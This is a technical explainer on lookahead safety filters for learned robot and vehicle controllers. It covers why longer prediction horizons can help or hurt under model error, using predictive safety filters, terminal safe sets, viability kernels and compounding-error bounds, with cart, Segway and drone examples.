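# Why a longer horizon can make a lookahead safety check worse

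## What a lookahead safety check does

Before an automated system carries out an action, its lookahead safety check simulates what would follow. If the check finds a safe continuation, it allows the action. Otherwise, it blocks the action or replaces it with another. Engineers add these checks to robots, drones and cars whose controllers were trained with machine learning, because such controllers can perform well without any guarantee that they won't crash. Researchers have also begun to build them for software agents.

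The designer has to decide how far ahead the simulation should run. Looking further ahead catches more dangers, up to a point, if the model of the world is exact. If the model is imperfect, a longer simulation can cause the check to approve unsafe actions, reject safe ones, or end without an acceptable plan.

The state of a system is a set of quantities that is enough to predict its behaviour, such as the positions and speeds of a robot and the obstacles near it. A policy is a rule that picks an action from the state. The model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and it may consist of physical equations or a network trained on data. Feeding the model its own predictions, step after step, produces a simulated sequence of states called a rollout. A world model is a model learned from data that can simulate many steps this way, often in a compressed internal representation.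 Prediction error tends to grow during a rollout because each step starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. This growth is called compounding error. The horizon, N, is the number of steps or seconds ahead that the check simulates.

In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) use the term "safety filter" for a system that passes a proposed action if it can show the action to be safe, and otherwise replaces it. They distinguish safety from satisfying constraints, which are the designer's limits on states and actions, such as a minimum height for a drone or a maximum torque for a motor. A state is safe if some controller can avoid failure from it at all later times. A drone that flies towards a wall too fast to turn away has broken no constraint yet, but its state is unsafe because no controller can prevent the crash.

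The largest set of such states defines an ideal filter, which overrides an action only if the action would take the system out of the set at the next step. For most robots, nobody can compute this set. The computation required by the exact numerical method grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at six variables. Simulating ahead from the present state takes less computation, but no simulation can run forever. The usual remedy is a terminal safe set, made up of states from which a known controller keeps the system safe forever, such as those of a robot standing still with nothing moving around it. If the simulated plan ends inside that set, a finite number of steps is enough to establish safety for all later time.

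### The predictive safety filter

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) gives the check a compact mathematical form, called a predictive safety filter. The filter sits between a learning algorithm and a physical system. It uses techniques from model predictive control, a method that plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action of the plan, and then plans again from the system's new state.

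Let s be the present state, v the action that the learning algorithm proposes, and f the model. At every time step the filter looks for N actions, u(0) to u(N−1), together with the states x(0) to x(N) that the model predicts for them, so as to solve this problem:

```
minimise     ‖v − u(0)‖

subject to   x(0) = s
             x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i))     for i = 0, …, N−1
             x(i) ∈ X                   for i = 0, …, N−1
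             u(i) ∈ U                   for i = 0, …, N−1
             (x(i), u(i)) ∈ Z           for i = 0, …, N−1
             x(N) ∈ T
```

The filter minimizes the top line, which is the distance between the proposed action v and the first action of the plan. If a safe plan can start with v, the distance is zero and the filter leaves v unchanged. The objective doesn't include task performance, which is left to the learning algorithm.

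The plan must start from the system's actual state, and each later state must be the one the model predicts from the previous state and action. X is the set of allowed states and U the set of allowed actions, and the plan must respect these constraints at every step. Z is the set of state-action combinations for which the model is trustworthy, and the simple version of the filter assumes the model is exact there. The last line requires the final state to lie in T, the terminal safe set.

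When the filter finds a plan, it sends only u(0) to the motors. One step later, it measures the new state and solves the problem again, with the window of N steps moved forward by one. It also stores the last plan that met all the constraints. If no plan meets them at a later step, the problem is infeasible, and the filter continues with the rest of the stored plan. This is one kind of fallback, which is whatever runs when the check finds no plan. Other designs use a backup controller or stop.

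*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the later version of the same paper, tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that a learning algorithm had to swing from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees). The angle had to stay between −90 and 190 degrees, so the pendulum could reach the top but go no more than 10 degrees past it. Each time step lasted 0.02 seconds and N was 50, so the filter looked one second ahead. The terminal safe set was all angles within 30 degrees of hanging, at speeds of no more than 30 degrees per second, where the known controller applies no torque. The filter therefore left a torque unchanged only if it could be the first of 50 that would bring the pendulum back near the bottom, moving slowly, one second later.

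This scheme never computes the full set of safe actions. An action is in the set if the problem has a solution that begins with that action, and the filter checks this by solving an optimisation at every step. This spares the designer the exponential computation, but the filter relies heavily on f. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) concede in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model assumptions can make such a filter fail. The full version of the 2018 filter allows for model error by constraint tightening, which means shrinking the allowed region in the check so that prediction error cannot carry the real system outside the true one. Its guarantee then holds with a probability that the designer sets, which is 95 per cent for the pendulum.

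### Searching, simulating and predicting

The predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan that starts with a given action, and approves the action if at least one exists. The optimiser can choose every later action in the plan, so each step added to the horizon adds one more place where the plan can break a constraint, but also one more action with which to avoid doing so. A longer horizon also makes the search larger. The pendulum filter chose 50 numbers at each step. For a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, Wabersich and Zeilinger used a horizon of 20 steps with three inputs per step, so the filter had to choose 60.

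Other checks leave out the search and simulate a fixed policy. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, pairs a learned policy with a backup policy whose only job is to bring the robot to rest somewhere safe. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward.) The check works like this:

1. Simulate one step of the learned policy from the present state.
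2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the rollout reaches the terminal safe set without first leaving the allowed states, carry out the learned policy's action.
4. If it leaves the allowed states, or the N steps run out, carry out the backup policy's action instead.

For a walking robot, the learned policy moves the robot as fast as possible, and the backup policy slows it to a standstill. The robot seldom stops completely, because the learned policy takes over again as soon as the check succeeds. The check requires no optimisation, so its computation grows only in proportion to N, and the backup policy can itself be a trained network.

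In Bastani's check, the horizon N limits how long the backup policy has to reach the terminal safe set. For a given state and action, raising N can therefore turn a rejection into an approval, but never the reverse. A check with no terminal safe set, which only runs a policy forward and looks for a violation within N steps, can become stricter as N rises but never more lenient, because extra steps can add violations but can't remove earlier ones. So even when a check simulates a fixed policy, whether a longer horizon makes it more cautious or more lenient depends on the test applied at the end of the rollout.

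A third kind of check simulates nothing at run time and instead uses a safety critic, a network trained to estimate whether the system will stay safe over the horizon. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained one for a simulated four-legged robot, where a scuffed foot may lead to a fall only several steps later. They recorded runs of the robot and labelled each state 1 if no failure followed within H steps and 0 if one did. The critic learned to predict this label. At run time, the filter makes the smallest correction to the proposed action that keeps the critic's score from dropping too fast.

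For a learned critic, the horizon H is built into the training labels, so changing it means relabelling the data and training again. Lengthening H can only turn labels from 1 (safe) to 0 (unsafe). The labels also reflect what the policy did at the time, which may be far worse than the best any controller could have done from the same state. As H grows, a recoverable state is more likely to be labelled unsafe because of a mistake the policy made much later in the run. Ju and colleagues partly correct for this by giving an unsafe label less weight the further off the failure was. A critic's predictions are not fed back into it, so its errors don't compound in the strict sense, but what it has to predict still gets harder to learn as H grows. Hsu and colleagues also caution that filters built on neural critics come with no guarantees of their own.

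### Horizon, task length and discount factor

The check's horizon is how far ahead it looks, and it can be changed without changing the length of the task. The pendulum had 120 steps to swing up, and at each step its filter looked 50 steps ahead. A delivery robot may work for hours with a filter that looks two seconds ahead.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) makes a related distinction for planning in general. The problem sets the evaluation horizon, over which performance is measured, and the designer chooses the planning horizon, which can be different.

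A horizon can also be measured in different units. In *Shield-Loco* (2026), a predictive filter for a four-legged robot, the horizon can be given as five footsteps or as about 150 steps of the physics simulator. The relevant measure for prediction error is the number of times the model takes its own output as input, while for safety it is the time the robot has to react.

Many learning systems use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, instead of a fixed N. An event k steps ahead gets weight γ^k, so later events count less and γ acts as a soft horizon. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats discounting as a fixed chance, 1−γ, that the process ends at each step. The expected length is then 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Jiang and colleagues note that planners which search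 a tree of possible futures usually use the same formula to set their search depth from γ.

The weight declines gradually, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. At γ = 0.95, the first 20 steps carry about 64 per cent of the total weight and later steps carry the other 36 per cent. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses a stricter measure, the number of steps after which half the weight is gone, which is between 13 and 14 for the same γ. "About 1/(1−γ)" is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate.

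Discounting enters safety critics through an equation that *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, takes over from earlier work by Fisac and colleagues. If ℓ(x) measures how close a state x is to failure, larger being worse, and x′ is the next state under the policy, the critic learns a value V that satisfies

```
V(x) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(x) + γ · max{ ℓ(x), V(x′) }
```

The maximum makes V depend on the worst future moment, and γ sets how strongly. As γ approaches 1, V approaches the worst value of ℓ over all later time. A collision at step 30 has no effect on a check with a hard horizon of 20 steps, but it still slightly affects the output of a critic with γ = 0.95. Raising γ in a critic is therefore like raising N in a check with a hard horizon.

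### What counts as worse

A longer horizon makes a check worse if it worsens something that an experimenter can count, and four rates cover most of what matters.

A false acceptance occurs when the check passes an action that leads to a violation. A false rejection occurs when it blocks or changes an action that would have been safe. The false acceptance rate is the share of unsafe proposals that the check passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of safe proposals that it blocks or changes. Both rates are zero for the ideal filter of Hsu and colleagues.

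False acceptances can be detected because a violation eventually follows, although it may take some work to establish which action made it unavoidable. False rejections are harder to count because the blocked action never happens, so the experimenter has to replay it in a simulator accurate enough to substitute for the real system. Papers often report related measures instead of these two error rates. *Shield-Loco* reports how many planning steps ended in a plan with a predicted violation, how many time steps the robot spent touching an obstacle, and how far the filter moved the robot's footsteps from the original plan. These don't give the error rates because the filter may have already flagged a plan that led to contact, and a large change to the footsteps may have been necessary.

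The two error rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. With a short horizon, the check passes 20 of the unsafe actions and stops 9 of the 900 safe ones. With a longer horizon, it passes only 5 unsafe actions but stops 180 safe ones. The false-acceptance rate falls from 20 per cent to 5, the false-rejection rate rises from 1 per cent to 20, and the total number of mistakes rises from 29 to 185. Whether the check is now worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Passing an unsafe action does little harm if a robot vacuum cleaner bumps a chair, but can do great harm in a car. Neither rate means much without the other, because a check that stops every action has a false-acceptance rate of zero. Both rates can also rise together, because a less accurate forecast can underestimate the danger in one state and overestimate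 it in another.

Fallback use is the share of time steps at which the check finds no plan and something else takes control. In Bastani's scheme, every rejection hands control to the backup policy, so rejections and fallback steps are the same events. The predictive safety filter often rejects an action but still has a plan, so it adjusts the action slightly and continues. For that filter, a rise in fallback use is a separate symptom that a count of rejections would not show.

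Task success is the share of runs in which the system does its job. It needs its own column because a filter can avoid every violation by preventing all movement. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic and took the motorway exit instead. Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum was a milder case. When they built the filter's model from 10 data points, the pendulum made only cautious swings, but with 18,000 points it swung all the way up.

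## What a longer horizon gains when the model is right

If a predictive safety filter has an exact model and its search always finds a plan when one exists, a longer horizon can't add false acceptances or false rejections. It can remove false acceptances if the plan doesn't have to end in a terminal safe set, and false rejections if it does.

### Why the accepted states shrink or grow

Let f, X, U and T stand, as before, for the model, the allowed states, the allowed actions and the terminal safe set. Three sets of states are enough for the argument:

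```
A(N)   some N actions in U keep x(0), …, x(N) in X
B(N)   some N actions in U keep x(0), …, x(N−1) in X
       and bring x(N) into T
K      some endless sequence of actions in U keeps every state in X
```

A check without a terminal safe set accepts the states in A(N), and a check with one accepts those in B(N). K is the viability kernel, the set of states from which safety can last for ever. The ideal filter of Hsu and colleagues would use exactly this set. The three are nested:

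```
T = B(0) ⊆ B(1) ⊆ B(2) ⊆ …  ⊆  K  ⊆ … ⊆ A(2) ⊆ A(1) ⊆ A(0) = X
```

The right-hand half holds because any state in A(N+1) has a safe plan of N+1 actions, and the first N of those actions also keep every state in X, so the state is also in A(N). Similarly, K lies inside every A(N) because the first N actions of an endless safe sequence are a safe plan of length N.

The left-hand half holds because a plan that ends in T after N actions can be extended by one. Inside T, the known controller always has an allowed action that keeps the system in T. Appending that action gives a plan of N+1 actions that still ends in T, so every state in B(N) is also in B(N+1). Appending the controller's actions forever gives an endless safe sequence, so every B(N) lies inside K. Kamaldar (2026), in *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control*, uses a related step with a fixed horizon,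 dropping the first action of the last plan and appending the known controller's action to get a candidate plan for the next time step. Extending a plan this way needs a controller that can hold the system in T. Without one, the system might be able to reach T in exactly 10 steps but not in 11.

The same nesting applies to actions. In an allowed state s, a check with horizon N approves an allowed action v if the next state, f(s, v), is in A(N−1) for a check without a terminal safe set, or in B(N−1) for a check with one. Without a terminal safe set, the check's only mistakes are approving unsafe actions, which lead to states in A(N−1) but outside K. With one, its only mistakes are rejecting safe actions, which lead to states in K but outside B(N−1). So for any fixed list of proposed actions, each type of check has one error rate that is zero at every horizon and another that can only fall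 or stay the same as N rises.

Nesting alone doesn't guarantee that the sets ever reach K. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) calls A(N) the "viability kernel until time N" and describes it as an approximation of K from above. If A(N+1) equals A(N), the sequence has reached K, because every state in the set has an action that leads to another state in the set, and the system can keep choosing such actions forever. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) describes the usual way to compute the kernel, which is to replace the continuous range of states with a finite grid. A shrinking sequence of finite sets must eventually stop changing, so on a grid some finite horizon is always exact.

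B(N) can stay smaller than K at every horizon, because some safe states may have no route to T. For example, a satellite without fuel in a stable orbit is safe, but if T contains only landed spacecraft, no plan of any length can bring the satellite into T.

The condition on the search matters as much as the condition on the model. Some checks simulate one fixed policy and have no terminal safe set. As their horizon grows, the set of states they accept shrinks towards the set from which that policy stays safe for ever, which may be much smaller than K. Even with a perfect model, a longer horizon can therefore make such a check reject states that a better controller could have saved.

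### A cart that has to stop before a wall

A cart that moves towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s² needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. At this speed, the viability kernel therefore contains every distance from the wall of 10 metres or more.

Suppose a check without a terminal safe set looks 1 second ahead when the cart is 8 metres from the wall. Full braking for 1 second takes the cart 7.5 metres, so at least one plan avoids the wall within the horizon, and the check accepts the state. At the end of that second, the cart is half a metre from the wall, still moving at 5 m/s, and needs another 2.5 metres to stop, so it crashes even with full braking from the start.

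Now suppose the check has a terminal safe set, made up of all states in which the cart is standing still. No plan can stop the cart from 10 m/s within a 1-second horizon. The check therefore correctly rejects the state at 8 metres, but it also rejects the states at 20 metres and at a kilometre.

Within a horizon of h seconds (h ≤ 2), a cart under full braking travels 10h − 2.5h² metres. The table shows this distance, the speed at which a cart that starts that far from the wall hits it under full braking, and the result for the check with a terminal safe set.

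| Horizon | Accepted from, no terminal set | Speed at the wall from there | Accepted from, standstill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.4 m | 7.5 m/s | never |
| 1 s | 7.5 m | 5 m/s | never |
| 1.5 s | 9.4 m | 2.5 m/s | never |
| 2 s | 10 m | 0 | 10 m |
| 3 s | 10 m | 0 | 10 m |

Both checks are exact at horizons of 2 seconds or more, so looking further ahead changes nothing. At shorter horizons, the check without a terminal safe set wrongly accepts a range of distances 2.5(2 − h)² metres wide, where h is the horizon in seconds, so each additional half second removes less of the error than the one before. The check with a terminal safe set does not improve at this speed until the horizon reaches 2 seconds, when it becomes exact.

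A short horizon causes problems even when the check runs again at every step. If the cart's controller never brakes by itself, a filter with a 1-second horizon and no terminal safe set doesn't intervene until the cart is 7.5 metres from the wall. The filter then brakes fully, but the cart still hits the wall at 5 m/s. A filter with the same horizon that requires a standstill approves an action only if the cart can stop within a second afterwards. A cart that starts from rest therefore never gets much faster than 5 m/s, even on an empty track. The filter's false rejections effectively limit the cart's speed, and doubling the horizon would double that limit.

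### Simulated cars and a Segway

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran almost the same experiment in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated car that could brake at up to 10 m/s² in front of an obstacle. The controller knew the exact equations of motion, planned in steps of 0.1 seconds with no terminal safe set, and braked as little as its constraints allowed. They varied n, the number of steps for which the plan had to avoid a collision, and ran the controller from each starting state to see whether it crashed.

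With a small n, the check accepted states from which a collision was already unavoidable. The car also crashed from some states that were safe at the start, because the short horizon let the controller use up its braking distance. As n rose, the accepted region shrank and the region from which the car stayed safe grew. At n = 10, both almost matched the viability kernel. Ten steps last one second, which is how long this car takes to stop from 10 m/s. The same pattern appeared in a simulation of a unicycle that had to get round a circular obstacle. The unicycle has four state variables, compared with the car's two.

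Yang and colleagues also prove that this double effect holds in general when the constraints are no stricter than the real ones. A shorter horizon is a weaker constraint, since every plan that is safe for 10 steps is also safe for 5. Weakening the constraint can only enlarge the set of states that the check accepts now, and can only shrink the set of states from which some plan will pass the check at every later step, whichever permitted choices are made. If a designer makes the constraints stricter than the real ones, for instance by adding a margin, the second effect is no longer guaranteed.

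The evidence for the Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, comes from *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025). Their filter uses a control barrier function, a function of the state that is zero or negative on a set of safe states and that some allowed action can always keep from rising above zero. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that limits how fast the function rises. Such functions are hard to design by hand, so Knoedler and colleagues compute one by simulating a fixed policy from the present state and taking the worst constraint value along the rollout. If the rollout never ended, this would give a valid barrier function for any policy. They stop after a finite time and ignore what would follow, so the check has no terminal safe set.

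In a simulation without disturbances, a Segway had to keep its handlebar within 54 degrees of upright and stay within a limited stretch of ground while the controller always asked for maximum acceleration. With a horizon of 5 seconds, the filter overestimated the safe region, and the Segway failed from a starting state that the filter had classified as safe. With 10 seconds, the estimate was much more accurate. With 30 seconds, the safe region was not visibly smaller than with 10. The plots cover only these three horizons, so they show that the benefit levels off but can't place the sufficient horizon more exactly than between 5 and 10 seconds.

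Knoedler and colleagues also prove that a finite horizon is enough if, from every state the check accepts, the worst moment of the endless rollout comes before some fixed time. Any horizon longer than that time then gives a valid barrier function, because the part of the rollout it ignores can't contain anything worse. The condition holds if the policy brings the system to a safe steady state within that time. For the cart under full braking, the worst moment is when it stops, because it is then closest to the wall. This helps explain why engineers often get good results from model predictive control without a terminal safe set. Their horizons are long enough for the danger to pass before the simulation ends.

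### A larger terminal set can replace a longer horizon

The cart's terminal safe set was as small as it could usefully be. If it had contained every state with enough room to brake, the check would have been exact at any horizon, even a single step. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) states that if the terminal set is already the largest set in which a controller can keep the system, the check accepts exactly that set at every horizon, but the accepted set grows with N if the terminal set is a single resting point.

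*Stable MPC with maximal terminal sets and quadratic terminal costs* (2024) gives a numerical example of how much a larger terminal set can shorten the horizon a planner needs. The system has two state variables and starts just inside a corner of the largest possible terminal set. With the smaller terminal set that belongs to a standard linear controller, the planner needs a horizon of at least 26 steps to find any plan from there. With the largest set, it brings the system to rest at every horizon length.

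Computing the largest set is rarely possible for a realistic robot, so designers usually compute a small terminal set in advance and let the simulation extend it. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, did this for a 1:28 scale remote-controlled car on a track 80 centimetres wide. Their terminal safe set contains states close to steady driving along the centre line, at a constant speed and with the car pointing the right way, so the car doesn't have to stop. They calculated the set for 21 curvature values between the sharpest left and right turns.

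A filter that kept the car inside this set at all times would rule out most racing. With prediction, the car may leave the set as long as some plan brings it back within 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds at 80 updates per second. This lets it cut a corner or run close to the edge of the track. In one test, a human driver deliberately failed to steer round bends and swerved towards the walls, and the filter kept the car on the track. In another, a neural network learned to drive by imitating an expert controller. The filter intervened repeatedly in the first round of training, but hardly ever made a large correction in a later one.

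Tearle and colleagues name two ways to improve such a filter, a longer horizon and a larger terminal set. They worked on the terminal set because memory and processing time limited the horizon. They didn't test other horizons, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each extra step would help. The theoretical guarantee also covers only stretches of constant curvature, although the changes between stretches caused no problems in practice.

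### Smoother corrections

A filter can also use lookahead to choose a better correction. When a controller keeps pushing the system towards a limit, a standard filter stops the controller at the last moment, then lets it push again, so the system switches rapidly back and forth near the limit. This switching, called chattering, causes wear and jerky motion, and it can take the system into conditions for which nobody has tested the model.

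The standard filter chatters because it minimises only the change to the first action. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, count later changes as well. At each time step, their filter first simulates the controller over the next M steps. It then looks for a safe plan that minimises

```
Σ  w(j) · ‖π(x(j)) − u(j)‖²       for j = 0, …, M−1
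```

where π(x(j)) is the action that the controller would take at step j, u(j) is the action in the plan, and w(j) = 0.85^j gives later steps less weight. M = 1 gives the standard filter. A larger M makes it worthwhile to correct a little now if this avoids a large correction later.

The number of steps over which the plan must meet the constraints is a separate setting, which the researchers kept at 20 in simulation and 10 on a real drone. Raising M therefore doesn't change which states the filter accepts, and the nested sets above don't affect the result.

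The team simulated a cart with a pole hinged on top. The cart had to follow a back-and-forth path while keeping the pole within 9.2 degrees of vertical. The model was very accurate. The team tested three controllers, two of them trained by reinforcement learning, from ten starting states each. Compared with the standard filter, the multi-step filter reduced the rate of change of the cart's inputs by up to 73 per cent and the largest single correction by up to 52 per cent.

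The drone, a small Crazyflie quadrotor, had to follow a path that extended 1.5 metres to either side, while the filter kept it within 0.75 metres and below 0.5 m/s. The drone's model was less accurate, so the filter tightened its constraints to allow for the error. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 time steps.

| | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of inputs (m/s) | 30.3 | 23.2 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
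| Largest correction (m) | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Time steps corrected | 76 | 81 | 175 | 194 |

Near the limits, the drone's oscillation shrank from 16.3 centimetres to 3.6, but the filter corrected more than twice as many time steps at M = 10 as at M = 1. Many of the additional corrections presumably changed actions that the standard filter would have passed as safe, which makes them false rejections in the strict sense. They seem worthwhile here, because the corrections were smaller in total and the flight was much smoother. The number of rejections can therefore rise even as the filter improves.

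### Where the gain levels off

In the braking and Segway examples, extending the horizon stops improving the verdict at about the time the system needs to get out of danger. That time is 2 seconds for the cart and between 5 and 10 seconds for the Segway. It also depends on the state. At 20 m/s, the same cart would need 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. A fixed horizon therefore has to cover the slowest recovery the system may face, and is longer than necessary the rest of the time.

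When the model is right, the only harm in an overlong horizon is the extra computation. In the tests of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, solving the problem took about 7 per cent longer with M = 2, 22 per cent longer with M = 5 and 60 per cent longer with M = 10. Lengthening the plan itself can add even more. Kamaldar compares methods whose computation grows in proportion to the horizon with others whose computation grows with its cube. Extending the cart's horizon from 2 seconds to 4 would double the computation in the first case and increase it eightfold in the second, yet at 10 m/s the filter would make the same decisions. With an imperfect model, the extra two seconds would also add prediction error.

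## How prediction error grows with each simulated step

When a model is imperfect, a longer horizon gives its prediction errors more steps to compound. How fast they grow depends on the model's single-step accuracy and, even more, on whether the model shrinks or enlarges errors from earlier steps.

### A bound on the error

Suppose the real system and the model start from the same measured state and receive the same actions. Let e(i) be the distance between the predicted and real states after i steps. Two numbers limit how fast this distance can grow. The first is the one-step error ε, the largest possible distance between the model's prediction and the real next state when the model's input is a real state. The second is a factor L such that if two input states are a distance d apart, the model's predictions for the next step are at most L·d apart.

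At each step, the model turns the inherited error e(i) into at most L·e(i) and adds a new error of at most ε. This gives a bound on the error after N steps:

```
e(0)   = 0
e(i+1) ≤ L · e(i) + ε

e(N)   ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(N−1))
       = ε · (L^N − 1) / (L − 1)      if L ≠ 1
       = ε · N                        if L = 1
```

For a one-step error of 0.01, the bound has these values:

| | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
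|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| L = 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 11.6 |

When L is below 1, errors from earlier steps shrink, and the total cannot exceed ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 here. When L is 1, earlier errors persist and every step adds the same amount. When L is above 1, earlier errors grow with each step. At L = 1.1, the error from the first step alone can reach 1.07 by step 50.

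How much a better model helps also depends on L. Suppose a check can tolerate an error of up to 0.5. Halving ε extends the longest usable horizon from 50 steps to 100 when L = 1, but only from 18 to 25 when L = 1.1. When L = 0.9, the error stays within the tolerance at any horizon.

The error bound is a worst case because it assumes that the model makes its largest possible error at every step, always in the direction that the model amplifies most. A small bound guarantees a good prediction, but because real errors partly cancel, the prediction can also be good when the bound is large.

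### States that the training data do not contain

A developer can estimate ε from recorded data by comparing the model's prediction from each recorded state with the state that actually followed. L is harder to estimate because it depends on how the model responds to its own incorrect predicted states, which may be unlike anything in the data.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) illustrates the problem with a simple video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts the next image from the current one. A single image doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so the model sometimes puts it in the wrong place. It can predict everything else perfectly. The flaw seems minor because a player can score without hitting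 a bullseye.

In a rollout, however, the misplaced bullseye produced an image that never appears in the real game. The model had never trained on such an image, so it made more mistakes, and its next input was even less like the real game. After a few steps, its predictions no longer reliably contained the targets, so the model was useless for planning. Yet it had the lowest one-step error that a model of its type could reach. Another model of the same type made the same mistakes on real images but still gave sensible predictions from incorrect ones, so its rollouts stayed usable. In the bound, the two models have the same ε but very different values of L.

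Drift away from the training data can make a model unstable even if the real system is not. Suppose the real system leaves differences between states unchanged, so its own stretching factor is 1. Suppose also that the model's one-step error is 0.01 on real states but rises by 0.1 for each unit of distance from them. The error then obeys

```
e(i+1) ≤ e(i) + 0.01 + 0.1 · e(i) = 1.1 · e(i) + 0.01
```

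and can grow as in the bottom row of the table, even though the real system belongs in the middle row.

Talvitie's remedy is to train the model on its own mistakes, with a wrong state from one of its rollouts as the input and the correct next state as the target. In the version of Shooter with moving bullseyes, a planner that used this model played well, while planners with conventionally trained models did not.

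When Talvitie applied this remedy with a single model for every step of the rollout, performance collapsed as the training rollouts grew towards 15 steps, even though the bullseyes now stood still and a perfect model was possible. Training on a badly wrong image can train the model to predict that targets appear out of nowhere, which leads to worse errors in the next round. In random systems, the method also counts an error against a perfect model when chance outcomes differ, such as when a real coin lands heads and the simulated coin lands tails.

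### Measurements of compounding error

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured which properties of a system and its model most affect error growth. Their main test used a simulated linear system with three state variables, whose stability they set with a single number ρ, called the pole. In the long run, a difference between two states of this system shrinks if ρ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so ρ plays much the same role as L. For each value of ρ, they trained neural networks on 100 recorded runs and compared the networks' rollouts with another 100.

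When ρ was well below 1, the error soon levelled off. It became much larger as ρ approached 1, and above 1 it grew so fast that the researchers could not plot it. The system's dynamics affected the error more than anything else they varied.

Random disturbances raised the error level but did not make the error grow faster. Going from 3 state variables to as many as 81 made the error grow rapidly in one test, but only because the larger systems also stretched differences more. Once the researchers limited the stretching, the error started higher in larger systems but grew no faster. Network design also affected accuracy, but no design was best on every system.

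An error that levels off can still be large. Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the error levelled off when the predictions were already useless for control. For comparison, they included a "model" that predicts zero for every state variable at every step. On the linear system, its error was comparable to that of the neural networks, even though it can't be used for control.

The team also used data from a real 27-gram quadrotor, mostly from flights of 1 to 5 seconds, recorded at two control frequencies. Over the same number of steps, the model for the lower frequency was clearly more accurate, even though its steps covered more time. A designer might therefore reduce compounding error by using fewer, longer steps, but the check can then miss a brief violation between steps.

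### The best rollout length in theory

The bound describes only the downside of simulating further. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) weigh it against a benefit in *When to Trust Your Model*. They study a learning algorithm that trains in a model to save time on the real robot. If every rollout started at the beginning of a 1,000-step task, most of the simulated experience would be unreliable. Their algorithm instead uses branched rollouts, which start from a state the real robot has visited and simulate the current policy for k steps.

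The theorem concerns the policy's return, which is its total discounted reward. It limits how far the real return η can fall below η_branch, the return calculated from branched rollouts:

```
η ≥ η_branch − 2 · r_max · [   γ^(k+1) · ε_π / (1−γ)²
                             + γ^k · ε_π / (1−γ)
                             + k · ε_m / (1−γ)   ]
```

Here r_max is the largest possible reward in one step and γ is the discount factor. The policy shift ε_π measures how much the current policy's action choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data. The model error ε_m measures how much the model's predictions differ from the real system on the states the current policy visits. Both use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

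The first two terms come from the policy shift. Each rollout starts from a state that the old policy reached but the current policy might not have. The first term covers the resulting difference in states, which builds up over time, and the second covers the difference in actions. Both shrink as k grows, because discounting reduces the weight of everything outside the k simulated steps. The third term comes from the model error and grows with every simulated step.

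The first two terms add up to γ^k · ε_π / (1−γ)². Going from k to k+1 steps therefore lowers the bracket by γ^k · ε_π / (1−γ) and raises it by ε_m / (1−γ), so another step helps as long as

```
γ^k > ε_m / ε_π
```

With γ = 0.99, the best rollout length depends only on the ratio of model error to policy shift. It is 230 steps if the ratio is one tenth, 69 if it is one half, 11 if it is nine tenths, and zero if the two are equal. Even a very accurate model doesn't justify long rollouts if the policy has barely changed since it collected the data, because the real data are then almost as relevant as the rollouts and contain no model error.

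An earlier version of the theorem used only the model's error on the old policy's states and assumed that the error could rise by twice the policy shift under the new policy. The ratio is then at least 2, and the best rollout length is always zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error rose as the policy moved away from the data. The error rose more slowly for models trained on more data, so the best length can be greater than zero.

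The model-error term grows in proportion to k and contains no factor L. Total variation measures how likely a prediction is to be wrong, regardless of the size of the error. These probabilities can add up from step to step, but they can't multiply the way distances do when L is above 1.

### Early experiments on rollout length

Janner and colleagues tested rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. The best schedule started with 1-step rollouts and gradually lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Using single steps throughout kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the robot learned less well from them than from shorter ones. At 500 steps, the rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. Three of the team's six tasks used only single-step rollouts, and none used more than 25 steps.

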